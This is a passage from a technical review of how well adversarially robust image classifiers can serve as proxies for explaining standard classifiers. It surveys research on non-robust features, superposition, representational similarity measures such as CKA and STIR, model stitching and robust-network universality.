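$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt5}\right)=\Phi(2.24)\approx 98.7\%,$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

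Suppose an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.2. The average score can then drop by 0.2 + 40 × 0.2 = 8.2, from 5 to −3.2, and accuracy falls to about 8%. The mean of *r* only falls from 1 to 0.8, but the mean of *n* falls from 0.1 to −0.1, so any positive weight on *n* lowers accuracy under attack. The best robust classifier therefore uses only *r*. It is right on Φ(1) = 84.1% of unmodified inputs and 78.8% of attacked ones.

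The two classifiers agree on about 84% of unmodified inputs, but a perfectly faithful explanation of the robust one includes only *r*. The standard classifier would still be 97.7% accurate using *n* alone.

Errors transfer poorly too. The standard classifier misclassifies fewer than 5% of the inputs that the robust classifier gets wrong, so nearly all of the robust classifier's errors would be false alarms about the standard one. The standard classifier makes few mistakes, and the robust classifier shares about 57% of them. The weakness found with the proxy is real, but it affects the standard classifier much less often than the proxy's errors suggest.

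The accuracy gap does not show how much of the standard model's score comes from features the proxy ignores. In this example, the robust classifier is 14.6 points less accurate than the standard one, but it ignores the features that produce 80% of the standard model's average score. The gap is close to the 13 points that a ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet at ε = 3.

The example also shows why a robust gradient is readable. The difference between the two class averages points in the direction (1, 0.1), almost entirely along *r*. The standard classifier's gradient, (1, 40), is at an angle of 83° to that difference, while the robust classifier's, (1, 0), is at 6°. The robust gradient looks like the visible difference between the classes because it leaves out *n*. Ilyas and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this result for their general model.

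Weaker adversarial training doesn't remove *n* completely, but it can still reverse the order of importance. For small ℓ2 attacks, Ilyas and colleagues show that adversarial training learns the correct means but overestimates each variance σ² as

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where 1/λ grows with ε. If 1/λ is 0.1, the weight on *r* falls from 1 to 0.84 and the weight on *n* from 40 to 0.85. The share of the average score that comes from *n* drops from 80% to about 9%. An explanation of this classifier would mention both features, but it would rank them the wrong way round for the standard model.

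### What the relabelling experiment can establish

The worked example uses made-up numbers. The best evidence that real networks resemble it is the relabelling experiment, but the online journal Distill published several objections to that experiment in 2019.

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh pointed out that some of the 63.3% accuracy with random labels could come from robust features. For example, a feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack might be able to shift it by 0.1. Random labels reduce the feature's correlation with the label to 0, but pushing each image towards its new label raises the correlation to 0.1, and a network can learn from that. Shifted labels prevent this. If every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the correlation starts at −1 and the attack can only raise it to −0.9, so a network that relied on the feature would misclassify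 ordinary cats and dogs. The 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels is therefore the safer estimate of what a network can learn from non-robust features.

Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), raises a problem with the definition, which can count a useful robust feature plus a useless fragile one as a single non-robust feature. A proxy that kept only the robust part would then lose nothing of value. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer that the shifted labels rule this out as a full explanation. If it were, the attack would flip only the useless part, and the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images.

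Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He searched for perturbations that fool one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different seeds, still classify the image correctly. Under ℓ2 attacks, these perturbations fooled their target 99.3% of the time and a newly trained network 1.7% of the time, while ordinary attacks fooled the newly trained network 82.5% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations, the resulting network classified only 2.8% of ordinary images correctly.

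He also built a simple dataset of all-black and all-white images with some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. There is a classifier for this dataset that withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a ResNet-18 that had memorized the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of 0.01.

Lacking quirks of this kind doesn't make a proxy worse, because they don't help the deployed model classify ordinary photographs. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They distinguish mere sensitivity to a perturbation from reliance on a feature that helps with new images, and claim only that such reliance occurs.

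It is harder to determine how much a standard model relies on non-robust features, because the shifted-label result depends on the attack. Engstrom and colleagues read the result as a preference for non-robust features, since the new network followed them on 43.7% of test images and the visible features on 16.2%. When Nakkiran ran the experiment with ordinary ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the network followed the visible features more often. With ℓ2 attacks five times as large as the original ones, they were 33.2% and 27.3%. An attack may also make non-robust features much stronger than they are in any photograph. The experiment shows that these features exist and are enough to classify images, but it doesn't measure their share of an ordinary prediction, which was 80% in the worked example.

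### Small parts of meaningful patterns

A proxy could still be a good guide if non-robust features respond to the same things as robust ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many of them do. They distinguish three types:

- **Type A** features are robust and commonly respond to patterns that people recognize, such as a dog.
- **Type B** features are non-robust and respond to small, predictive parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
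- **Type C** features are non-robust and respond to artifacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the recognizable patterns.

To look for type B, they built *robustified* test sets of inverted images. They made these images from test photographs, using Ilyas and colleagues' method and networks with different values of ε. They tested four kinds of network on them. The "zero-robust" network learned from perturbed images with random labels, and the "negative-robust" network from perturbed images with shifted labels. The robust network had ε = 1/2. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

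| Test images | Standard network | Robust network | Zero-robust network | Negative-robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 86.5% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Inverted, ε = 0 | 58.3% | 9.93% | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Inverted, ε = 1/32 | 83.7% | 11.1% | 26.2% | 11.3% |
| Inverted, ε = 1/16 | 79.9% | 18.2% | 23.3% | 11.1% |
| Inverted, ε = 1/4 | 75.1% | 70.5% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Inverted, ε = 1/2 | 69.2% | 86.5% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
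| Inverted, ε = 1 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 21.4% | 13.2% |

Features transferred much better from the robust network to the standard one than in the other direction. The standard network correctly classified 69.2% of the images that carry only the features of a robust network (ε = 1/2), while the robust network scored 9.93%, about chance, on images built from a standard network. These latter images still look like the random images they started from, and the robust network does not respond to the faint changes that make a standard network represent them differently.

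The 69.2% result is encouraging for proxies because it shows that the standard network can use the features the robust network detects, but it doesn't show that the standard network mainly relies on them. The worked example shows a similar pattern. If *n* keeps its random variation but loses its link to the label, the standard classifier is still right 67% of the time using *r*, although *r* normally supplies only a fifth of its score. If *r* loses its link to the label instead, the robust classifier falls to chance.

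The robust network did better in a second experiment on nine groups of ImageNet animals, scoring 41.9% on images built from a standard network. Springer and colleagues put chance at 11.1%, but the groups are very unequal. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes they cover. If the test images follow those proportions, a network that only classified the visible starting image would match the assigned label about 37% of the time. The 41.9% may therefore also be close to chance, and the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

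The zero-robust network directly tests for type B features. It should have learned only non-robust features, yet it classified 23.4% of the ε = 1/2 images correctly. Leakage of robust features could explain some of that accuracy. The negative-robust network controls for this leakage because any robust features it learned point to the wrong class. Only type B features should lift it above chance, and it scored 14.3%.

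With 10,000 test images, a score of 14.3% is too far above 10% to be due to sampling error. Springer and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because robust features lower the score. The network also learned poorly, scoring 21.9% on the original test images, compared with 43.7% for the equivalent network of Ilyas and colleagues. The control therefore supports the existence of type B features in CIFAR-10 networks, but it is too weak to show that they outnumber type C features.

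A proxy's usefulness depends on whether the deployed model relies on type B or type C features. Suppose the robust model responds to the whole shape of a bird feeder and the deployed model responds to the fine texture of its red plastic, a type B feature. The proxy's picture of a feeder gets the detail wrong, but photographs of feeders contain both the shape and the texture, so testing the deployed model on them would still expose the error. If the deployed model instead relies on some faint trace of how hummingbird photographs were compressed, a type C feature, nothing in the proxy's picture would lead anyone to test for it.

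The table also supports using proxies that are only slightly robust. The standard network scored highest, 83.7%, on images inverted from a network with ε = 1/32, compared with 58.3% on images from another standard network. Adversarial examples made on slightly robust networks also fooled standard networks more often, most of all near ε = 1/16. Springer and colleagues suggest that robust features are more universal, meaning that different networks tend to learn the same ones. But as ε increases further, a robust network starts to lose features that standard networks use.

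### Impurities and shortcuts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer an account more favorable to proxies. They argue that adversarial training mostly removes a small impurity from each feature, rather than adding or removing whole features. They prove this for networks with one hidden layer, on artificial data in which each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary. During standard training, each neuron learns its own pattern but also picks up tiny weights on a great many others, which they call a *dense mixture*.

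Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.003 on each of 10,000 others. An ordinary image might contain 100 of the others, each with strength 0.1 and a random sign, which would change the neuron's activation by about 0.003. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can shift all 10,000 by 0.005 in the same direction, which changes the activation by 0.15, fifty times as much. These small weights make the neuron fragile but have almost no effect on ordinary images.

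If real networks worked this way, a robust proxy would be a cleaned copy of the standard model, and its explanations would carry over well. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the correlation between each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training in AlexNet and ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, and describe values of around 0.8 or more as typical. But they started adversarial training from the standard network's weights, and a proxy trained from scratch might not be as close to any particular standard network. Even at a correlation of 0.8, 36% of a neuron's squared weight norm lies outside its original direction.

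The experiment also differs from the theory in accuracy. In the proof, both networks classify ordinary inputs almost perfectly, but adversarial training lowered the ResNet-34's accuracy on unmodified images from over 80% to just over 65%, so it probably removed more than impurities.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are really features. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by inversion and trained networks on them by four methods. One was supervised training with labels, and the other three were self-supervised, meaning the network learns from the images alone, for example by filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with the original images.

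By this measure, robust features kept at least 0.791 of the original accuracy under every training method. Non-robust features did well under supervised training but kept only 0.307 under the worst method. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

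This result does little to justify using a robust proxy to explain a supervised classifier, because supervised training makes those shortcuts useful and an explanation ought to reveal them. It does suggest that what a proxy misses depends on how the deployed model learned. A robust supervised network may miss different things when used to explain a standard model built on self-supervised features.

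Li and colleagues also weaken the evidence from the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Models given ordinary supervised training on inverted "robust" images reached at most about 12% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The data therefore can't be the only source of fragility, and part of a robust model's robustness must come from how it computes its features.

### Features that share neurons

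Recent work attributes the fragility to how networks store features. A network can use *superposition* to represent more features than it has neurons, giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. If three features are spread evenly around a two-neuron plane, any two directions have a dot product of −0.5. An attacker can then raise the reading of the first feature by 0.2 without changing that feature, by lowering each of the other two by 0.2.

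Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, the standard network had twice the average interference of the robust one.

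Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure superposition directly in ImageNet networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions in a large learned set. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of ResNet-18 networks more accurately as ε rose from 0 to 5, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also activated many more features, an average of 351 in the last stage compared with 126 for clean images.

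On this view, the perturbations in the relabelling experiment combine many useful features that happen to interfere with the target class. Each feature could be meaningful even though their sum looks like noise. Gorton and Lewis offer this as an interpretation and did not repeat the experiment to test it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the same feature can be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. This makes fragility a property of how the network encodes the feature rather than of the pattern in the image. For example, a robust proxy and a standard model could both rely on a bird's beak, but only the standard model's use of it would be easy to attack.

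In the simplest networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, interference accounts for all of the fragility. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attacks failed to produce a single adversarial example. In image classifiers, the overlap between class directions predicted the effects of attacks best when the network represented its classes in few dimensions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, had a similar effect in a layer with 384 dimensions. As it cut the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in the corresponding layer for 1,000 classes, so how much of its fragility comes from overlap there would depend on how many dimensions it effectively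 uses. Overlap could also occur in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is always the cause.

If robust models have less superposition, their neurons would be easier to read because each would respond to fewer things. But a network that stores fewer features in the same number of neurons has to lose some, and Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why robust models are less accurate. Their account does not limit the loss to meaningless patterns. A robust model might lose the wing bar that distinguishes two similar birds, and a search of its features would then miss something that people could easily have recognized in the deployed model.

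## How much robust and standard networks represent in common

The second premise requires the standard model to detect the features that the robust model represents. A wing bar that only the standard model represents would be a miss, which this premise doesn't cover. For the bird feeder, we can test the premise directly by training a linear classifier on the standard model's neural features. Most published comparisons are broader and compare a whole layer from each network, summarizing the result in one number. That number covers thousands of neurons but can mislead about any single feature.

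### One number for two layers

The usual number is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). To compute it, researchers run the same *n* images through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives two tables, *X* and *Y*, with a row for every image and a column for every neuron. After subtracting each neuron's average, they compute

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

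where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ measures how much one neuron in the first network and one in the second vary together across the images. The numerator adds up the squares of these entries over all pairs of neurons. The denominator scales the result so that a layer compared with itself scores 1, while two layers whose neurons are all uncorrelated score 0. The layers can have different numbers of neurons, and their order doesn't matter. If each layer has only one neuron, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two.

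Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared every layer of a standard network with every layer of a robust one that had the same architecture and training data. They used wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on two small subsets of ImageNet, and found very low similarity on all three datasets. The standard networks contained blocks of neighbouring layers whose representations resembled each other but differed from those of layers outside the block. The robust networks had no such blocks, and even layers far apart resembled each other. Making the CIFAR-10 networks up to eight times as wide changed this very little.

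Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds and compared the layer just before the class scores. Similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.967 between two standard networks and 0.937 between two robust networks, but only 0.536 between a robust and a standard network. By this measure, adversarial training changes a network far more than a new seed does.

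A low CKA does not refute the second premise, because a standard network can detect everything the robust one does, and a good deal more, and still score low. CKA gives the most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a robust layer has one neuron, which responds to feeders, and the standard layer has an identical neuron plus an unrelated one whose activation has three times the standard deviation. If the feeder neuron has variance 1, the unrelated one has variance 9, and the CKA is 1/√(1² + 9²), or 0.11. Yet the standard network detects feeders exactly as well as the robust one, which a linear classifier on its features would show.

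CKA can also overstate similarity. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, imagines one network with a neuron that detects cats' ears and another with a neuron that detects cats' tails. Photographs that show one usually show the other, so the two neurons' activations are correlated. If 90 photographs in 1,000 show ears, 90 show a tail and 80 show both, the correlation is 0.88 and the CKA is 0.77. A neuron that detects feeders in a proxy and one that detects beaks in the deployed model would appear similar for the same reason. Other measures based on correlations across ordinary photographs have this flaw too.

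### Separating features that occur together

Inverted images, which Ilyas and colleagues used to build their altered datasets, can show a cat's tail without its ears. Jones takes a *seed* image from one class, such as a toucan, and optimizes it until the network represents it like a *target* image from another class, such as a cat. If the network detects only tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail. The procedure adds no ears because they would not bring the image's representation any closer to the target's. The second network's ear neuron therefore stays at zero on this image.

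Repeating this for many pairs gives a dataset in which the features the first network ignores no longer tend to appear with the ones it uses. Suppose 90 of 1,000 inverted images have a tail, and 90 others have ears left over from their seed image. The CKA between the tail neuron and the ear neuron is then about 0.01, compared with 0.77 on the photographs.

The method depends on gradient descent making few unnecessary changes to the seed image. Many images would produce the same neural features, including the target photograph itself, and a search that ended at that photograph would bring back every feature that goes with the tail. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, show a case where the method seems to have worked. When the target was a fish against a dark background, the images inverted from two robust ImageNet networks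 gained the fish's fins and texture but not the background. Images inverted from standard versions of the same networks looked almost identical to the seed.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, applied the method to networks with different architectures. For nine architectures trained on ImageNet, Jones reports an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary validation images. The average was much lower on inverted images, so much of the similarity measured in earlier work came from features that merely occur together. As the researchers made a network more robust, it became more similar to networks of every other architecture they tried, regardless of how robust those networks were.

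They also found that the overlap between robust and standard networks is asymmetric, and each direction bears on a different claim about a proxy. An image inverted from the robust network carries only the features of the target that the robust network represents. If the standard network responds to this image much as it does to the target, it must be detecting those features, as the second premise requires. An image inverted from the standard network carries what the standard network represents, so the robust network's response to it tests coverage, or how much of that a proxy would pick up.

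Jones draws from these results the boldest claim in this literature, that analysing one robust network "can reveal insight into every other neural network". He words it as a possibility, and it extends an idea that some of the same researchers published earlier. In *Uncovering Universal Features*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggested that a single *slightly* robust network might give insight into every standard network trained on the same kind of data. The difference between slightly robust and robust matters. The word "insight" matters too, because studying one network can tell us something about another without explaining most of what the second one does.

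### What two networks both ignore

Nanda and colleagues developed nearly the same test independently and published enough numbers to compare the two directions. Their measure asks whether changes that one network ignores also leave the other unaffected. They start from random noise and optimize it until network A represents it almost exactly as it represents a given photograph. They do this for a whole set of photographs *X*, which gives a set of synthetic images *X′*, and then compare network B's responses to the two sets:

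$$\text{STIR}(B\mid A)=\text{CKA}\big(B(X),\,B(X')\big),$$

averaged over several sets. STIR stands for "similarity through inverted representations". A value near 1 means that B, like A, hardly distinguishes the synthetic images from the photographs. The measure has a direction because one network may ignore much more than the other. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same output for every image ignores everything that any other network ignores.

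The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The robust networks were trained with ε = 1 in the ℓ2 norm. The last column shows the share of synthetic images that both networks labeled the same.

| Images made from | Tested on | CKA on photographs | STIR | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | Another standard network | 0.967 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 35% to 52% |
| Robust network | Another robust network | 0.937 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 89% to 90% |
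| Robust network | Standard network | 0.536 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Standard network | Robust network | 0.536 | 0.41 | 14% |

The third row is the best evidence for the second premise. These images started as noise, so if the standard network gives one the same label as the robust network, it is almost certainly responding to features the robust network represents. The labels matched for 56% of the images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

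Images made from one standard network (first row) were no better at reproducing another standard network's labels than images made from a robust network, and their STIR was only slightly higher. On this test, a robust network is nearly as good a guide to a standard network as a second standard network is. The CKA on photographs suggested the opposite, possibly because it was measured on training images. Standard networks classify these almost perfectly, so any two of them will sort the images into the same ten tight groups, whatever features they use.

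Robust networks capture little of what standard networks represent. When the images came from a standard network, the robust network gave the same label only 14% of the time, close to chance. This matches the results on robustified test sets, where a robust network barely responded to features inverted from a standard one.

Shared invariances therefore fall when the training types differ, from above 0.9 for two robust networks to 0.51 or 0.41 for a robust and a standard one. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network with weaker adversarial training, using one attack step instead of ten, which raised its accuracy on unmodified images from 80.4% to 87.2%. STIR for a standard network tested on its images was practically unchanged at 0.52, while CKA on photographs rose from 0.56 to 0.64.

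All these figures describe synthetic images chosen without regard to the second network. Nanda and colleagues also searched for images that the first network represents like the photograph but the second represents as differently as possible. STIR then fell below 0.1 for every pair, even when both networks were robust. Networks that agree on nearly all ordinary synthetic images can therefore disagree almost completely on some inputs.

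### How strong the adversarial training should be

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and a deployed model is more likely to have been trained on ImageNet. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) measured how a ResNet-50's robustness parameter affects how well its features carry over to twelve standard ImageNet networks. They chose 10 target images and 990 starting images, all from different classes. For every pair, they perturbed the starting image to bring its features in the ResNet-50 as close as possible to the target's, without changing any colour value by more than 16/255. They then passed all 9,900 perturbed images through each standard network and measured how similar each image's features were to its target's.

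The measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of neural features are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. The table shows seven of the twelve networks. ViT, CCT and CLIP are transformers, and the others are convolutional networks. CLIP was trained to match images with captions.

| Standard network | ε = 0 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
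| Xception | 0.462 | 0.531 | 0.594 | 0.572 | 0.543 | 0.449 | 0.404 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.379 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.321 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.584 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.112 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.109 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CCT | 0.048 | 0.109 | 0.202 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.144 | 0.093 |
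| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.325 | 0.379 | 0.455 | 0.452 | 0.434 | 0.353 | 0.314 |

Scores in the table can be safely compared only within a row. Neural features are often non-negative, so two unrelated images can have a fairly high cosine similarity, and the table doesn't give this baseline for each network. CLIP's high scores may mostly reflect a high baseline.

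For every network, transfer rose with ε and then fell. It peaked at ε = 0.1 for seven of the eight convolutional networks and at higher values, between 0.25 and 1, for the transformers. By ε = 3, a common strength in diagnostic work, about four-fifths of the average gain over a standard source had disappeared. For four of the twelve networks, including Xception and DenseNet121, the ε = 3 source did worse than a standard ResNet-50. For ViT, it still did almost twice as well, at 0.120 compared with 0.066.

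Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network ignores many non-robust features that the standard networks rely on, so perturbations made with it don't change those features. They conclude that researchers can study a single slightly robust network and find properties that apply "across all non-robust networks". The table supports choosing a slightly robust network over the alternatives, but "all" is too strong because similarity to ViT never exceeds 0.206.

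The same paper tested attacks aimed at a class score. These resemble feature visualization, since both optimize an image to raise a score in the proxy. With a standard ResNet-50 as the source, Xception gave 45.9% of the perturbed images the intended label, and ViT gave 3.9%. At ε = 0.1 the figures were 77.2% and 33.4%, and at ε = 1 they were 56.1% and 36.0%. But disturbing a few easily disturbed features can be enough to change a label, which makes these results weaker evidence of how many features two networks share, so Springer and colleagues also ran the test on neural features.

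### Whether the fall at high ε is real

The limit of 16/255 makes the fall at high ε harder to interpret. A robust network is trained so that its neural features change slowly as the pixels change. A perturbation that moves a standard network's features all the way to the target may therefore move those of an ε = 3 network only part of the way. The altered image would then lack the target's features even by the robust network's own measure, and a low similarity in Xception would not measure what the two networks share.

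Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 image by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 change of about 24. The robust ResNet-50 images of jays and dive cages described earlier were allowed an ℓ2 change of 35 just to raise one class score. Matching 2,048 neural features at once is probably harder. Jones's code sets the limit at 1,000, which is more than twice the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, so it did not restrict his inversions.

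This could explain why the two studies disagree. Jones and colleagues allowed unlimited changes and found that similarity to other networks, even standard ones, kept rising with robustness. Springer and colleagues limited the changes and found that similarity peaked and then fell.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, treat two networks as similar if adversarial images made on one often fool the other. This method assumes that the attack works perfectly on the network it was made for, and they warn that adversarial training can break that assumption. A failed attack on a robust network then looks like a difference between the two networks.

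The limit probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Xception's score already drops between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, and even at ε = 0.5 a change of 24 is almost fifty times what the network was trained to resist. On CIFAR-10, where the inversions had no such limit, a standard network's accuracy on robustified images also fell, from 83.7% at ε = 1/32 to 56.3% at ε = 1. So robust and standard networks probably do share fewer features at high ε, but the size of the loss at ε = 3 on ImageNet remains uncertain. One could settle this by measuring how closely each perturbed image matches its target in the ResNet-50 itself, then comparing only images that match equally well.

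The proxy's architecture also matters. Hwang and colleagues analyzed 69 standard ImageNet networks and found that the basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, affected similarity more than any other design choice. A robust ResNet-50 used to study a standard transformer therefore differs from it in two major ways, architecture and adversarial training.

### Joining half of one network to half of another

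All these measures compare activations, but how the rest of the network can use them matters more. *Model stitching* tests this directly. It freezes the early layers of one trained network and the late layers of another, and trains a simple linear map between them. If the combined network works, the early layers provide information that the late layers can use.

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched together robust and standard ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using a trained map to connect the early layers of one to the late layers of the other. They tried this after each of the network's eight blocks. When they trained the map for ordinary accuracy, the combined network did about as well as the two originals at every position, whichever network came first. A standard network's early layers therefore carry enough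 information for a robust network's late layers to classify ordinary images.

This favours the second premise, but two further experiments make it weaker evidence. In one, Balogh and Jelasity cut a robust network in two and stitched the parts back together with a simple map. At almost every cut position, the stitched network was more accurate than the original and much less robust. The map had changed which features the network used, so a successful stitch doesn't show that the two parts already used the same features. In the other, they joined CIFAR-10 networks to one trained on photographs of house numbers. The last blocks were still interchangeable, although detecting digits has little to do with detecting animals and vehicles. By that stage, both networks sort their images into ten groups, and a linear map can easily match ten groups to ten others.

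They then trained the map on adversarial examples to see whether the stitched network could also be robust. Stitching two robust networks together worked well. A standard network followed by a robust one kept some robustness only when the join was in the first few blocks. When the join was in the middle or later, the stitched network was either accurate but not robust, or it assigned most images to a single class. With the robust network first, stitching worked in the last few blocks, where the two networks' functions are most alike. The representations differed most in the middle of the network.

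For a proxy, the success on ordinary images matters more than the failures under attack, because a deployed classifier mostly receives ordinary photographs. It can detect a feeder in these even if an attacker could easily disturb the neurons involved. This fits Stevinson and colleagues' account, in which the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another.

### Do robust networks converge?

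Based on their results, Jones and colleagues propose a *modified universality hypothesis*, that robust networks trained for the same task learn the same features, whatever their architecture or starting weights. The original hypothesis applied to all networks. If the modified version is right, it hardly matters which robust network serves as the proxy.

Other work also finds that standard networks are more idiosyncratic. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used images called metamers, which are much like inverted images. Metamers built from the late layers of standard networks were usually completely unrecognizable to people and to other networks. How well other networks recognized a metamer was a good predictor of how well people did. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore peculiar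 to that network. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard, ANN-Based Brain Models* (2025) reports a similar result in networks used to predict the brain's responses to images. Perturbations made with one standard model did not transfer to the others, while those made with robust models transferred more readily.

Klabunde and colleagues tested the hypothesis more thoroughly, using networks trained on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They added three other similarity measures in case the earlier result was an artifact of CKA. On ImageNet, all four measures showed that networks' representations become more alike as ε rises. There was no consistent trend on ordinary images from the two smaller datasets, but on inverted images similarity rose with ε for all three datasets.

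By contrast, two robust networks predicted the same label for ordinary images less often than two standard ones did, and agreement kept falling as ε rose. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because less accurate networks have more errors to disagree about, but agreement was far below the maximum their accuracies allowed. By three of the four measures, representations were slightly more alike for the images on which the networks disagreed, so the disagreements didn't come from images that the networks represented differently.

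That left the final linear layer, which converts neural features to class scores. Klabunde and colleagues removed it from robust networks with ε = 3 and trained a new one on the same features. The resulting networks were less accurate on unmodified images and somewhat less robust, but they agreed with each other more than either the original robust networks or standard networks did. The main exceptions were pairs that included a ResNet-18, whose retrained version performed badly. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the networks' features become similar only late in training, which leaves the final layer too little time to converge.

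This complicates proxy research, because Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder in a component of the "hummingbird" score, which combines neural features using the weights of the network's final layer. If those weights differ between robust networks, the feeder might contribute a lot to one network's hummingbird score and little to another's, even though both detect feeders equally well. Repeating a search with a second robust network would show how much the list of suspected spurious features depends on the choice of proxy.

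What a robust network represents also depends on the method used to make it robust. Nanda and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES and MART, two variants that balance accuracy and robustness differently. The networks had similar accuracy and robustness, but generally shared only about half of their invariances by the STIR measure. Networks from ordinary adversarial training and TRADES shared more with each other than either did with networks from MART.

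Architecture still makes a difference. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, built metamers from several networks at once, switching between them every few steps so that the images would work for all of them. Late-layer metamers from three robust convolutional networks were recognizable. Those from four robust transformers looked natural, but other classifiers often failed to recognize them.

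Klabunde and colleagues compared networks only at the same ε, so they never compared a robust network with a standard one. Even complete universality among robust networks would mean only that they all had the same gaps, and would not make any of them a good guide to a standard network. Searching five robust proxies would then find little more than searching one, and their agreement could give false confidence that the list was complete.

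### Matching features one by one

A single similarity score can't show whether the features missing from the robust network include any that people would care about. Researchers would have to match individual features across the two networks and list those without a match. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers a way to do this. It learns a single set of features for several vision networks at once, instead of extracting features from each network separately and matching them afterwards. The method is meant for comparing architectures, but if applied to a robust and a standard ResNet-50, it could show which features both use, which only the standard network uses, and whether the latter include wing bars or just meaningless texture.

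No study of this kind seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Gorton and Lewis came closest, but they trained a separate autoencoder on each ResNet-18. This gives an idea of how crowded a network's features are, but not of whether two networks have the same features.

Their small artificial networks are more informative here, because the true features are known in advance. Gorton and Lewis drew each network as a graph, with links between features whose directions overlap. The robust networks had less overlap, but judging from the drawings, they found the patterns of links strikingly similar to those of standard networks trained on the same data. If image classifiers behave the same way, a robust network would resemble a standard one with less overlap between features, and most features found in the proxy would have a counterpart in the deployed model. However, a network with 20 neurons and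 100 independent features is much simpler than an ImageNet classifier.

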